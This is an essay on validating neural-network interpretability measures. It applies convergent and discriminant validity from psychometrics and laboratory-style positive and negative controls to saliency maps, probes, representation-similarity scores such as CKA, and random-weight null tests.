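# Convergent and Discriminant Validity, and Positive and Negative Controls, for Interpretability Measures

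## Measures, constructs and controls: the background

An interpretability measure is a procedure that takes a neural network and some data and returns a number, ranking or map, which users interpret as a description of the network's internal workings. Researchers use these measures to find out which parts of an image a classifier relied on, what a layer of a language model encodes, or which components carry out a task. Validating a measure means finding out whether its results track the property they are supposed to describe, called the target property.

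Psychologists have worked on the same problem for most of a century, because they cannot observe a person's anxiety or intelligence directly. Two of their ideas also apply to interpretability measures. Convergent validity is evidence that different measures of the same property agree. Discriminant validity is evidence that a measure does not track properties other than its target. Laboratory science adds negative and positive controls, which are cases where the experimenter already knows whether the target property is present. The measure should detect the property in a positive control, where it is present, and not in a negative control, where it is absent.

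### The main kinds of measure

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. These intermediate numbers are the network's activations. Most interpretability measures use activations or gradients, which give how fast the output changes as an earlier number changes.

A saliency map for an image classifier colours each pixel by the size of the gradient of the winning class's score with respect to that pixel. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that such a map can highlight influential regions without revealing how the model represents or uses them.

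A probe is a small classifier or regression trained to predict a property from a model's activations. A linear probe, the usual form, computes ŷ = g(Wh + b), where h is the activation vector at some layer, W and b are learned parameters, and g converts Wh + b into a prediction. If a probe identifies plural nouns from layer 6 activations with 95% accuracy, then grammatical number is decodable from layer 6, but later layers may not use it.

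A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to rewrite activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. People then name the features by looking at the texts that activate them. One common score, loss recovery, comes from putting the rewritten activations back into the model and seeing how well it still predicts text:

loss recovery = (L_rewritten − L_ablated) / (L_original − L_ablated)

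L is the model's prediction error, and "ablated" means that a component's activity has been removed or overwritten to see how the output changes. If the error is 3.0 in the intact model, 8.0 with the activations ablated and 3.5 with the reconstructed activations, loss recovery is (3.5 − 8.0)/(3.0 − 8.0) = 0.9. This measures the quality of the reconstruction as a whole, not whether a feature labeled "sarcasm" has anything to do with sarcasm.

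A circuit is a subset of a model's components said to carry out a particular task. Researchers also score circuits by ablation. Barez and colleagues use "sufficiency" for the share of the original performance that remains when everything outside the circuit is overwritten, and "necessity" for the share lost when the circuit itself is overwritten. Papers often report sufficiency scores as the circuit's faithfulness. In its general sense, faithfulness is how far an explanation reflects the computation that produced the model's output.

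Some language models write out reasoning steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The chain of thought looks like an explanation of the answer, but the model may have reached the answer by another route. One way to score its faithfulness is to delete or alter steps in the text and count how often the final answer changes. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper on false findings in the field, lists chains of thought among the explanations that are often unfaithful.

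### The model, the explanation and the grade

The model, the method that explains it, and the metric that scores the explanation are easy to confuse. Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023) write them as a chain in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*. The model f turns an input x into a prediction ŷ. The explanation method Φ takes x, f and ŷ and returns an explanation ê, such as a saliency map. The metric Ψ takes all of these and returns a single number q̂ for the quality of the explanation.

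Researchers can check a model's predictions against labelled test data, but they have no such labels for its explanations. They therefore also have no correct scores against which to check a metric that grades explanations. Hedström and colleagues give an example. They trained a network to recognise handwritten digits pasted onto photographic backgrounds, explained its predictions with three saliency methods, and graded the methods with two metrics, both intended to measure faithfulness. The plain gradient method ranked first under one metric and last under the other.

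The term "interpretability measure" covers both the explanation method and the metric, and validity questions arise for each. The model's own faults are a separate matter. For example, if a classifier has learned to recognise cows by the grass they stand on, a saliency map that highlights the grass is correct, even though it looks bad. A reviewer who judges maps by eye will prefer an incorrect map that neatly outlines the cow.

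### Why the target is out of sight

Interpretability researchers lack an answer key even though they can inspect every weight and activation of a network, which psychologists cannot do with a brain. A claim such as "this layer encodes whether a statement is true" describes what many weights do together, in terms that can't be read directly from the weights, and several incompatible claims of this kind can fit the same numbers. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats this as the field's deepest problem. Building the data by hand is of limited help. In the digit experiment, the digit determines the correct answer, but the network might rely on a single stroke of it, and Hedström and colleagues concede that only perfect knowledge of the model would yield true labels for explanations.

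Psychologists call a property of this sort a construct: nobody can observe it directly, and we know it only through measures and the theory connecting them. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, asked how to defend a test of such a property when no outside criterion is good enough to check it against. Their example is a questionnaire, test X, whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when told they have failed a psychology exam. As a prediction about sweating, that needs no further interpretation. Once somebody says that X measures proneness to anxiety, a rival reading appears, since X might measure academic ambition. So the investigator gathers more:

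- X correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale.
- Average scores are highest in patients with anxiety states and lowest in those with psychopathic personalities.
- X has next to no correlation with social class or vocational aims, which counts against the ambition reading.

No single result settles whether a measure captures its construct. Support comes from comparing the pattern of results with a theory that predicts which correlations to expect and which not to expect. Cronbach and Meehl called this web of expected relations the nomological network. Trochim's *The Nomological Network* explains that "nomological" comes from the Greek for "lawful". Some laws in the network connect constructs with each other and some connect observable things, but at least some must connect the construct to something observable, or the claim can't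 be tested.

They also wanted to estimate the degree of validity, while others wanted a yes-or-no verdict. If creativity is defined as independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge, then 0.40² = 16% of the test's reliable variation is irrelevant to creativity. If the test also correlates 0.60 with a laboratory task that does draw on creativity, then perhaps 0.60² = 36% is relevant. The share of reliable variation that reflects creativity is therefore tentatively between 36% and 84%, which is a wide range, but reporting it is more honest than calling the test "validated".

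The method applies to neural networks with little change. If researchers claim that a probe detects whether a language model regards a statement as true, their claim implies several predictions. The probe's score should be about the same for a sentence and its French translation, should flip when the sentence is negated, and should not correlate with sentence length. Pushing the activations along the probe's direction should change what the model then asserts. If a prediction fails, the probe may be faulty, or the model may not have any such single property. Cronbach and Meehl acknowledged the same ambiguity for correlations between tests.

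Campbell and Fiske (1959) observed in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* that every score reflects both the trait and the procedure used to measure it, and that the procedure alone can make scores agree. In one set of ratings, teachers' intelligence correlated 0.63 with the quality of their voices, presumably because raters who liked a teacher gave higher marks on everything. Variation that comes from the measuring procedure rather than the property measured is called method variance. To detect it, Campbell and Fiske proposed measuring several traits by several methods and putting all the correlations in one table. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applied convergent and discriminant validity to fifty-six AI benchmarks.

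Half a century later, *The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) proposed a sharper definition, under which a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test's results. Correlations are not part of this definition. One reason to leave them out is that a test can correlate well with an attribute it doesn't measure. For example, a bathroom scale's readings correlate well with height across a crowd of adults, but the scale measures weight. On this account, research should examine how the attribute produces the score.

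*Validity in Psychological Testing and Scientific Realism* (Hood, 2009) describes an older disagreement behind this between Borsboom, who holds that validity belongs to instruments, and the psychometrician Samuel Messick, who holds that it belongs to the inferences people draw from scores. For neural networks, Borsboom's causal definition seems the better one, and it is more usable than in psychology because an experimenter can change one thing inside a network. It requires first that the model have a property like "regards this as true", and then that the probe respond to that property. Cronbach and Meehl's web of predictions remains the practical way to collect evidence on both points. Schimmack, in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, complains that few psychologists follow their 1955 advice, so the construct validity of many popular measures is unknown.

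### Repeatable and wrong

Reliability is the extent to which a measure gives the same result when repeated under conditions that differ only in ways that should not matter. Suppose a thermometer on a wall in full sun reads 34 °C three times in a minute, and a second one beside it also reads 34 °C, when the air is at 26 °C. The thermometer is highly reliable, but its readings largely reflect the sunlight on its glass.

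The standard formula for a score is X = T + E, where T is the average over endless repetitions and E is the random error on one occasion. Reliability is the share of the variance in X that comes from T. Because T includes any consistent error, such as the effect of sunlight on the instrument, a measure can have a reliability of 1.0 and still measure the wrong thing.

Some of the reliability of interpretability measures is automatic. A plain gradient map, for example, is a fixed calculation, so running it twice on the same image yields the same picture. Repeating a measurement is more informative when researchers vary something that should not matter, such as the random seed used to train a sparse autoencoder or the wording of a prompt. Hedström and colleagues stress that researchers can test reliability without any ground truth, which partly explains the appeal of such tests. Poor reliability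 counts against a measure, but good reliability does not show that the measure is valid.

### Controls in the laboratory

A polymerase chain reaction (PCR) test for a virus repeatedly copies a stretch of the virus's genetic material until there is enough to detect. When testing a patient's swab, a technician also runs two control tubes. The negative control contains water in place of the sample, and the positive control contains a known quantity of the viral material. The technician needs both control results to interpret the patient's result.

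| Positive control | Negative control | What the technician may conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | No signal | The test worked. The patient's result can be read either way. |
| Signal | Signal | Something has contaminated the run, or the reaction responds to more than the virus. A positive result from the patient is worthless. |
| No signal | No signal | The test failed to detect virus that was there, perhaps because an enzyme had gone off. A negative result from the patient is worthless. |
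| No signal | Signal | The run is broken, or someone has swapped the tubes. Nothing in it counts. |

Researchers use negative controls to guard against false positives and positive controls to guard against false negatives. Those who report that a layer contains no trace of a concept most need a positive control, but they also have the least incentive to run one.

The dose in a positive control also matters, because detecting a million copies of a virus doesn't show that the test would catch fifty. Technicians therefore dilute the control step by step until the test no longer detects the virus. For any measure, the equivalent limit is the minimum detectable effect, the smallest true effect it would reliably detect with a given amount of data. A null result rules out only effects larger than that.

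### The dead salmon

A well-known negative control in brain research used a dead salmon. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) divides the brain into thousands of small cubes, called voxels, and records a signal from each that depends on blood oxygen. Software then tests whether each voxel's signal differs between doing a task and resting. Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) applied this whole procedure to the salmon in *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*. They showed it photographs of people in social situations, with rests in between, and asked it what emotion each person was feeling.

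A voxel counted as active if it belonged to a cluster of at least three voxels with p-values below 0.001, a standard threshold at the time. A difference that large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand tests. Researchers who relied on a minimum cluster size usually set it between six and twenty voxels, but the team chose three because a salmon's brain is so small relative to the voxels. Sixteen of the 8,064 voxels met both criteria, including a cluster of 81 cubic millimetres inside the salmon's brain cavity.

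The number of tests explains most of the result. At a rate of one in a thousand, 8,064 tests should produce about eight false alarms. If the voxels were independent, the chance of getting none would be 0.999^8064, or roughly one in 3,000. Neighbouring voxels are not independent, partly because the software blurs the image before testing, so false alarms tend to occur in clumps and requiring a minimum cluster size gives less protection than it appears to. The team then applied two standard corrections for multiple tests. One limits the chance of any false alarm across all the tests, and the other limits the expected share of false alarms among the findings. No voxels remained under either correction, even with the limit relaxed to 25%.

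Statisticians already knew all of this, and every major software package included the corrections, but researchers often left them off. In the journal version, Bennett and colleagues counted the relevant 2008 articles in *NeuroImage* and found that 193 of 260 had corrected for multiple tests. At one conference poster session, 9 of 42 researchers had. The study won an Ig Nobel prize, a comic award for research that makes people laugh and then think, and Scientific American's blog post *IgNobel Prize in Neuroscience* credited it with changing how people think about corrections in fMRI.

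A dead salmon is still a rough control because it has no pulse, breathing or movement, all of which disturb scans of living people. A procedure that finds no activity in the salmon could easily report false activity in a living person. A better control is a matched null, a negative control that keeps everything about the real case except the property under test. This is hard to arrange for brains but easy for neural networks, where the usual negative control is a network with random weights.

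### The order of work

The checks build on one another, so it pays to run them in sequence.

1. State the predictions before looking at any results. Say what the target property is, where it should be present and absent, and which other measures should agree. Some predictions concern changes. Under a change that leaves the target property the same, the measure should stay the same too, which is invariance. Under a change that alters the property, it should move; if it does not, that is insensitivity, and from the outside the two look identical.

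2. Run the negative and positive controls. They come before any comparison between measures because two faulty measures can agree perfectly, as the two thermometers on the sunny wall did.

3. Test agreement with other measures of the same property, preferably ones that work in a different way. Campbell and Fiske put reliability and validity on one scale: agreement between near-identical methods is reliability, and the more the methods differ, the closer agreement comes to being evidence of validity.

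4. Test separation from measures of other properties. Doing this alone would be a mistake, since a random number generator separates beautifully from everything. Separation counts only for a measure that has already agreed with something.

5. Decide what may be claimed. Nearly all of these tests are necessary checks: any measure that tracks its target must pass them, and measures that do not track it may pass too. *Position* (2026), a paper on causal claims about networks' internal mechanisms, makes the same complaint about the field's usual validation metrics, which it calls necessary but not sufficient for the conclusions that researchers rest on them. The claim should therefore name the alternatives that the checks ruled out and the ones still standing. "This probe reads truth" is a much larger claim than "this probe's score survives translation and does not follow sentence length", and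 the second may be all that the evidence supports.

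## Invariance and insensitivity

The first step in validating a measure is to predict which changes to a model or its data should affect the score and which should not. Call the measure M, the target property T, and the change g. The change might be brightening an image, renumbering the neurons in a layer, or deleting a layer. T and M can each change or stay the same after g, which gives four outcomes.

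| | M stays the same | M changes |
|---|---|---|
| T stays the same | Invariance (correct) | Spurious sensitivity (error) |
| T changes | Insensitivity (error) | Sensitivity (correct) |

An unchanged score is ambiguous unless we know whether T changed. Suppose you blur a photograph for the classifier that recognises cows by the grass, and the saliency map still highlights the grass. The map is right unless the blur removed the grass's texture and the classifier now relies on the cow's outline.

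Testing only one row of the table is also a mistake, because a score can pass the tests in that row without measuring anything. A measure that returns 7 for every model passes every invariance test, and a random number generator passes every test that only requires the score to change.

### A model with two inputs

Take the model f(x) = 3x₁ + 0x₂ and the input (2, 5), so that the output is 6. Here are three candidate measures of how much the model relies on each input:

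- the gradient, which is (3, 0)
- the gradient times the input, which is (3 × 2, 0 × 5) = (6, 0)
- the input's own size, which is (2, 5) and ignores the model completely

Now suppose someone records x₁ on a scale that reads 4 higher. The input becomes (6, 5), and the model becomes f′(x) = 3x₁ + 0x₂ − 12, where the bias of −12 corrects for the shift. The output is still 18 − 12 = 6, and the two models agree on every other case too. A separate change to the original model sets the weight 3 to 0, so that the output no longer depends on either input.

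| Measure | Original | Input shifted, bias corrected | Weight set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (3, 0) | (3, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Gradient times input | (6, 0) | (18, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Input size | (2, 5) | (6, 5) | (2, 5) |

Input size fails both tests. It changes when only the recording scale has changed, and it is insensitive because it stays at (2, 5) when the model has stopped using its inputs. The gradient passes both tests. Gradient times input appears to fail the shift test, since its score for x₁ tripled while the function stayed the same.

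Gradient times input has a good defense. In a linear model, it gives the difference between the actual output and the output with that input set to zero. The shift changed what zero means, since zero on the new scale is −4 on the old one, much as zero kelvin is a different temperature from zero Celsius. On the new scale, the difference is f′(6, 5) − f′(0, 5) = 6 − (−12) = 18, so 18 is the correct answer. If the value that counts as "no input" moves with the scale, from 0 to 4, the score is 3 × (6 − 4) = 6, as before.

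Whether the measure failed therefore depends on its target, T. The shift preserved T if T is how much the output changes when x₁ increases by one unit, but if T is the contribution of x₁ compared with a reading of zero, the shift changed T and the score should have changed too. A researcher who says only that the measure captures "importance" hasn't chosen between these targets, so can't yet say whether the measure failed.

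### Shifting the inputs of a real network

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, ran this test on two copies of a network that recognises handwritten digits. One copy took pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other from −1 to 0. The copies had the same weights, and the team made their outputs match for every digit by correcting each first-layer bias by b₂ = b₁ − wᵀm, where w holds the neuron's weights and m is the shift. They required the saliency maps to match as well, and called this requirement input invariance.

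The maps from plain gradients matched across the two codings, but those from gradient times input did not. For integrated gradients, the result depended on the choice of baseline image. This method averages the gradients along a straight path from the baseline to the real image, then multiplies the average by the difference between the two images. The maps matched with a black baseline, because black was defined as the lowest pixel value in the data, which shifted from 0 to −1 along with everything else. They differed with a baseline of zeros, because zero is white in the second coding and the digit was therefore compared with a white image.

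The team then tried shifts that varied across the image. When they added a checkered pattern to every picture, the black baseline failed too, because a uniform baseline can't cancel a pattern. In their last experiment, they drew a cat by hand and worked out a shift that would make it appear in the saliency map. Several methods then showed a cat as the explanation for a digit, but PatternAttribution, which estimates its reference point from how the data vary, did not.

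Kindermans and colleagues grant that a sensible reference point depends on the task, and that normalising the data first would have kept many of the methods from failing under these particular shifts. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against default baselines than against the methods themselves. The result still matters in practice because people usually read such maps without asking what the baseline was.

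Input shifts are one of several changes that might count as harmless. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, also discuss implementation invariance, the requirement that two networks that compute the same function receive the same saliency map. This requirement is reasonable for a measure of how the output depends on the input. It would be a defect in a measure of circuits, because two networks can compute the same function with different components, and the measure should distinguish them.

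### Symmetries of the model

Some models need no correction because their design guarantees the same output after certain changes to the input. For example, a classifier of heart recordings can be built to give the same diagnosis wherever in the heartbeat the recording starts. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance*, Crabbé and van der Schaar (2023) used models with such symmetries to test explanations. They shifted heart recordings in time and reordered the atoms in descriptions of molecules, the points in 3D scans and the words in film reviews.

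The correct response depends on the form of the explanation. A list of the training examples that most influenced a diagnosis should stay the same when the recording shifts. A saliency map should shift with the recording, which is called equivariance. For an explanation e, an input x and a set G of symmetries, the two scores are:

invariance = average over g in G of s[e(gx), e(x)]

equivariance = average over g in G of s[e(gx), g·e(x)]

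Here s is a similarity score with a maximum of 1. Suppose a map over four time points is (0, 1, 0, 0), and shifting the input by one step changes it to (0, 0, 1, 0). With cosine similarity, that shift contributes 0 to the invariance score and 1 to the equivariance score. The map moved with the input, as it should, but a researcher who computed the invariance score would reject it.

Methods that compare the input with a random baseline, such as Gradient SHAP, were not equivariant even though the models were exactly symmetric. Classifiers that detect human concepts in a model's activations were invariant only when applied to invariant layers.

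Crabbé and van der Schaar also prove that averaging any explanation over all the symmetries makes it perfectly invariant. This result is useful to practitioners, but it holds even for poor explanations, so a perfect invariance score after averaging is not evidence of validity.

Approximate symmetry causes a different problem. In one image classifier, the predictions stayed almost the same under rotations and reflections throughout training, while the gradients lost their equivariance. Crabbé and van der Schaar treat this as fragility in the saliency methods. But the saliency maps may have correctly reflected a real change in the gradients, since nearly equal outputs don't prove that the model reached them in the same way.

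### Scoring consistency and sensitivity together

A researcher who optimises only for stability tends to end up with the constant measure. Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) describe this problem in *What Makes a Good Explanation?* for a common stability score, the largest value of ‖E(x′) − E(x)‖ / ‖x′ − x‖ among inputs x′ close to x, where E is the explanation. Capping this ratio makes the explanation insensitive to every small change, including those that alter the model's prediction. They recommend maximising stability only among explanations that remain faithful.

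Daroya, Sun and Maji (2023), in *COSE*, combine the two rows of the table in one number. Consistency is the average similarity of saliency maps before and after image changes that left the predicted class alone, once any flip or rotation has been undone. Sensitivity is the average dissimilarity of maps where the prediction changed, either because the image changed or because the maps came from different stages of training. The final score is the harmonic mean:

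COSE = 2 × consistency × sensitivity / (consistency + sensitivity)

A constant map has a consistency of 1 and a sensitivity of 0. The ordinary average of these scores is 0.5, but their harmonic mean is 0.

Grad-CAM, which builds a coarse heat map from a layer's activations, scored highest of seven methods, at 64.66%. A variant called Grad-CAM++ scored lowest, at 54.59%. Grad-CAM scored only 44.01% on one network trained to tell bird species apart. Daroya and colleagues suggest that its large highlighted areas hide the small differences that matter for this task.

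COSE's weakness is that it uses the prediction to decide whether T changed. A classifier can keep predicting "cow" while shifting its reliance from the grass to the outline, and COSE then penalises a map that correctly reflects the shift for being inconsistent. A class probability can also fall from 0.51 to 0.49 and flip the prediction with hardly any change in what the model relies on. Daroya and colleagues use stages of training because they doubt that anyone can predict how randomising a network's weights should change an explanation, but it isn't obviously easier to predict how a few more rounds of training should change it.

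*Evaluating Sensitivity Consistency of Explanations* (Tan, 2025) replaces the yes-or-no cutoff with a correlation. The method divides an image into patches and hides random sets of them, 5,000 times per image. It then estimates how much each patch affects the prediction and the explanation, and computes the rank correlation between the two effects. Tan includes random explanations as a baseline. Their expected score is zero, so they can't score well just by changing a lot.

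On handwritten digits, nearly every method scored above 0.6. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, layer-wise relevance propagation fell from 0.609 to −0.012, no better than the random explanations, while DeepLift had the highest score, 0.351. But DeepLift was among the weaker methods when Tan tested a larger model on ImageNet photographs. Passing the test on one model and dataset is therefore poor evidence that a method will pass on another. Tan also concedes that images with hidden patches look unlike anything in the training data, so the network's reactions to them may not be typical.

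### Measures of similarity between representations

Another family of measures compares the activations of two layers, or of two networks shown the same inputs, and returns a single similarity score. Designing such a measure largely consists of choosing its invariances, the transformations that leave the score unchanged. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, argue that the score should stay the same when the neurons are reordered, or when all the activations are rotated together or multiplied by the same constant. They argue that it should change when some directions are stretched more than others, because the scale of a direction affects how a network learns.

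Canonical correlation analysis (CCA), an older measure, also ignores that stretching. It treats two representations as identical whenever an invertible linear transformation turns one into the other. Kornblith and colleagues prove that such a measure gives the same score to all layers with at least as many neurons as there are inputs, provided the activations for the different inputs are linearly independent, because some invertible transformation connects any two such layers. With 1,000 images and 2,000 neurons, for example, this deliberate invariance would make CCA insensitive to the difference between a trained layer and a table of random numbers.

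They proposed centred kernel alignment (CKA) instead. It checks whether the pairs of inputs that are similar in one representation are also similar in the other:

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

The matrices X and Y hold the activations, with one row per input and each column's average subtracted. The norm ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. A value of 1 means the patterns of similarity match exactly, up to overall scale.

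*Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) tested whether measures of representation similarity respond to changes that matter (sensitivity) and not to other changes (specificity). It compared CKA with projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA), which gives more weight to some correlations than others, and with the orthogonal Procrustes distance, which rotates one set of activations to fit the other as closely as possible and adds up the squared differences that remain.

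The specificity test used pairs of BERT language models trained from different random seeds, on the assumption that matching layers should be similar. PWCCA failed because it put the two models' seventh layers further apart than the seventh layer was from any other layer of its own network. CKA distinguished layers well, and Procrustes could distinguish them once they were four or five layers apart.

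To test sensitivity, they deleted a layer's principal components, the directions along which its activations vary, starting with those of least variation. They counted a change as detected once the distance from the intact layer exceeded the usual distance between two random seeds. They used a probe for the sentiment of film reviews to measure how much information the layer had lost. The probe's accuracy started at 80%, compared with 50% for guessing.

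| Measure | Components deleted before detection | Probe accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

CKA is insensitive here because its formula uses squared activations, so the largest directions dominate. If a layer varies by 10 along one direction and by 3 along another, and the 3 is reduced to 0.3, the CCA distance between the original and changed layers is 0. The CKA distance, 1 minus the formula above, is 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the Procrustes distance is 0.068 on a scale from 0 to 2. If the information the probe needs lies along the small direction, CKA will barely reflect its loss.

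Ding and colleagues then tested their assumption that T stays the same when only the seed changes. They took 100 copies of BERT that differed only in the seed for fine-tuning, the last stage of training. The copies performed about equally well on ordinary test sentences, but on a harder set, where a shortcut based on shared words gives the wrong answer, accuracy ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. Differences in that accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.568 with PWCCA distances, 0.551 with Procrustes and 0.462 with CKA. The assumption was therefore partly wrong, because seeds can produce real differences in behaviour. PWCCA, which had failed the earlier test because it reacted to seeds, tracked these differences best. None of the measures did well everywhere, and on a test of numerical reasoning the highest correlation was 0.122.

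Procrustes was the steadiest of the three, and a much larger comparison partly supports this. *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) ran 24 measures through six tests on models of text, images and graphs. Procrustes ranked in the top half throughout, while CKA ranked first for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. Some measures did very well on one test and badly on another. In one graph network, the measure GULP ordered the layers perfectly but couldn't separate models that relied on a planted shortcut from models that didn't. CKA and Procrustes separated them without error.

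CKA also makes the opposite error. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey, describes how researchers altered several layers to produce whatever CKA scores they wanted while barely changing the models' behaviour. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) reports that CKA can give high similarity to unrelated random activations when there are many neurons and few inputs. A corrected formula largely removes that problem.

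A steady score is easy to mistake for a good one, because whether it shows invariance or insensitivity depends on what the measure is meant to track. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) describes changes to activations that leave the classes as easy to separate with a linear boundary as before. As the changes grew, CKA fell, while the paper's proposed measure dropped at first and then stayed at about 0.78. That steady score shows invariance if the target is how separable the classes are, but insensitivity if the target is the whole arrangement of the activations, which did change. The choice of target can matter a great deal, because *Contravariance Theory* (2026) constructs pairs of representations in which one can be predicted perfectly from the other by a linear formula, yet their CKA tends to zero.

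### Listing the changes and checking them

Researchers should first state the target precisely enough to tell whether a given change altered it, and they should also fix the measure's settings. *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (2026) found that CKA, Procrustes and a third similarity measure ranked 27 representations alike until its researchers changed a choice that the measures leave open.

Next, make one list of changes that should preserve the property and another of changes that should alter it. Beside each, write the expected effect on the score and a way to confirm the effect on the property without using the score. For the truth probe described earlier, the lists might begin like this:

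| Change | Property | Expected score | Independent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translate the statement into French | Preserved | Same | Ask the model about it in both languages |
| Add words that leave the meaning alone | Preserved | Same | Ask about both versions |
| Negate the statement | Reversed | Flips | Ask about both versions |
| Train the model on texts asserting the opposite | Reversed | Flips | Ask questions whose answers depend on the statement |

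If the model accepts the English sentence but rejects the French one, the translation did not preserve the property, and researchers should remove that item before looking at the probe's score.

The strongest of these checks is an algebraic proof that the two functions are the same, as in the bias correction. Behavioural evidence is weaker. Klabunde and colleagues checked that their models behaved as intended and adjusted the training where they did not, but they concede that two models with identical behaviour could still work differently inside. In the probe's case, a model might also output statements that it doesn't represent as true. When only behavioural evidence is available, it helps to test behaviour in more than one way, since the fine-tuned copies of BERT behaved alike until they were tested on the harder sentences.

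Researchers should decide in advance how large a difference counts as a change. Ding and colleagues used the distance between random seeds, which is sensible provided the seeds don't differ in the property itself. The property-changing manipulations should vary in size, because a score may fail to respond only to changes below its minimum detectable effect. Researchers should then run both lists of manipulations on the measure and on two dummy measures, one that returns a constant and one that returns random numbers. If either dummy passes, the lists are too unbalanced to use.

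Some results will still contradict the predictions, sometimes because the property did change after all. Concluding this afterwards requires evidence from outside the measure, and the revised verdict has to apply to every measure in the comparison, including those it makes look worse.

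## Negative controls: testing where the property is absent

Older people who get a flu vaccine go to hospital less often than those who don't, either because the vaccine works or because healthier people are more likely to get vaccinated. Comparing the two groups' hospital admissions before the flu season, when the vaccine has nothing to prevent, can help show which explanation is right. *Double Negative Control Inference in Test-Negative Design Studies of Vaccine Effectiveness* describes a study that did this. The gap between vaccinated and unvaccinated people was virtually the same before the season as during it, so much of the apparent benefit probably came from differences in who chose to get vaccinated.

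Lipsitch, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Cohen popularised this kind of check in epidemiology in 2010. Bots, Schultze and colleagues (2026), in *Negative controls and how to use them*, restate the rule from Lipsitch and colleagues as two conditions. The treatment must have no effect on the control outcome, and the control outcome must share the biases that could distort the real comparison. Pre-season admissions meet both conditions. The length of a patient's surname meets only the first, since neither the vaccine nor the patient's health affects it. Finding that vaccinated people have surnames of ordinary length would not show whether the vaccine study is biased.

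In interpretability research, a matched null must lack the target property but keep the same input text, network architecture, probe flexibility and number of features searched, since any of these could raise the score.

### Choosing what to randomise

A language model looks up each token (a word or piece of a word) in a table of vectors called embeddings. It then passes these vectors through a stack of layers called blocks, which mix in information from the surrounding words. Researchers can randomise some or all of these parts, or they can leave the network unchanged and randomise the labels or the directions they read from it.

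| Null | What it keeps | What a score above the null supports |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | The trained network and the inputs | The activations have some real relation to the labels |
| All weights random | The architecture and the inputs | Training made a difference |
| Blocks random, embeddings kept | What the trained network stores about single tokens | The trained blocks made a difference |
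| Random directions, or a random dictionary of the same size | The trained network's activations and the size of the search | These particular directions matter |
| Control task with random answers for each word | The trained network and the identity of each word | The probe is doing more than memorising words |
| Partly trained checkpoint | Everything learned up to that point | Later training made a difference |

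Shuffled labels are the easiest of these controls to beat. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (Zare, 2026) tested probes on five networks pretrained on EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity. The probes perfectly distinguished recordings from two datasets, with an AUROC of 1.000. AUROC is the chance that a classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. With shuffled labels, the average AUROCs fell to between 0.488 and 0.506. The networks' activations therefore differ between the datasets, but this control can't show whether the probes detected differences in hospital, equipment or patients.

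Randomising the weights was a more informative control. When Zare used one of the networks to distinguish healthy people from those with mild cognitive impairment or dementia, the pretrained version scored 0.570 and a version with fully random weights scored 0.667. A comparison with guessing alone would have suggested that pretraining helped slightly.

A null is also useless if the measure is invariant to the change it makes. Suppose a researcher multiplies a layer's activations h by a random rotation R and retrains a linear probe on the result. The new probe can use the weights WR⁻¹ in place of W, and since WR⁻¹(Rh) = Wh, it will make the same predictions as before. A random rotation is still a sensible null for a claim about individual neurons, because it mixes their activations together.

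### The Monte Carlo test

A single random network might score unusually high or low, so researchers should run several. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends a Monte Carlo test, which works as follows:

1. Choose the null and the score, for example a probe's accuracy on held-out sentences.
2. Run the whole procedure on the real network and record its score.
3. Create B null cases, such as B networks with different random weights, and run the whole procedure again on each.
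4. Count the null scores that are at or above the real score, and compute

p = (1 + number of null scores at or above the real score) / (B + 1)

Suppose the real probe scores 0.84 and the probes on 20 random networks score between 0.71 and 0.81. None of the random networks' scores reaches 0.84, so p = (1 + 0)/(20 + 1) = 0.048, which is below the usual threshold of 0.05. If one random network had scored 0.85, p would be 2/21 = 0.095.

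The formula adds 1 to the numerator and the denominator because the real score counts as one of the draws. If the real network were another random one, all 21 scores would be equally likely to be the highest, so the real score would rank first 1 time in 21. Leaving out the 1 would give p = 0, which 20 null runs can't justify. The formula controls false alarms for any B, and a larger B only permits smaller p-values. With 100 null runs, the minimum is 1/101, or 0.0099.

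Step 3 is easy to get wrong. If the researcher tuned the probe or picked the best layer on the real network, they must do the same on each null network, or the comparison will unfairly favor the real one. Testing many layers also raises the same multiple-comparisons problem as the dead salmon. With twelve layers, a standard correction divides the threshold by twelve, to 0.0042, which takes at least 239 null runs to reach. If the researcher instead scores each network by its highest score across all twelve layers, 20 runs are enough again, but the result applies to the network as a whole and not to a particular layer.

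Negative controls rarely take enough compute to justify skipping them. Resetting weights requires no training, and several nulls need only one pass of the data through the network.

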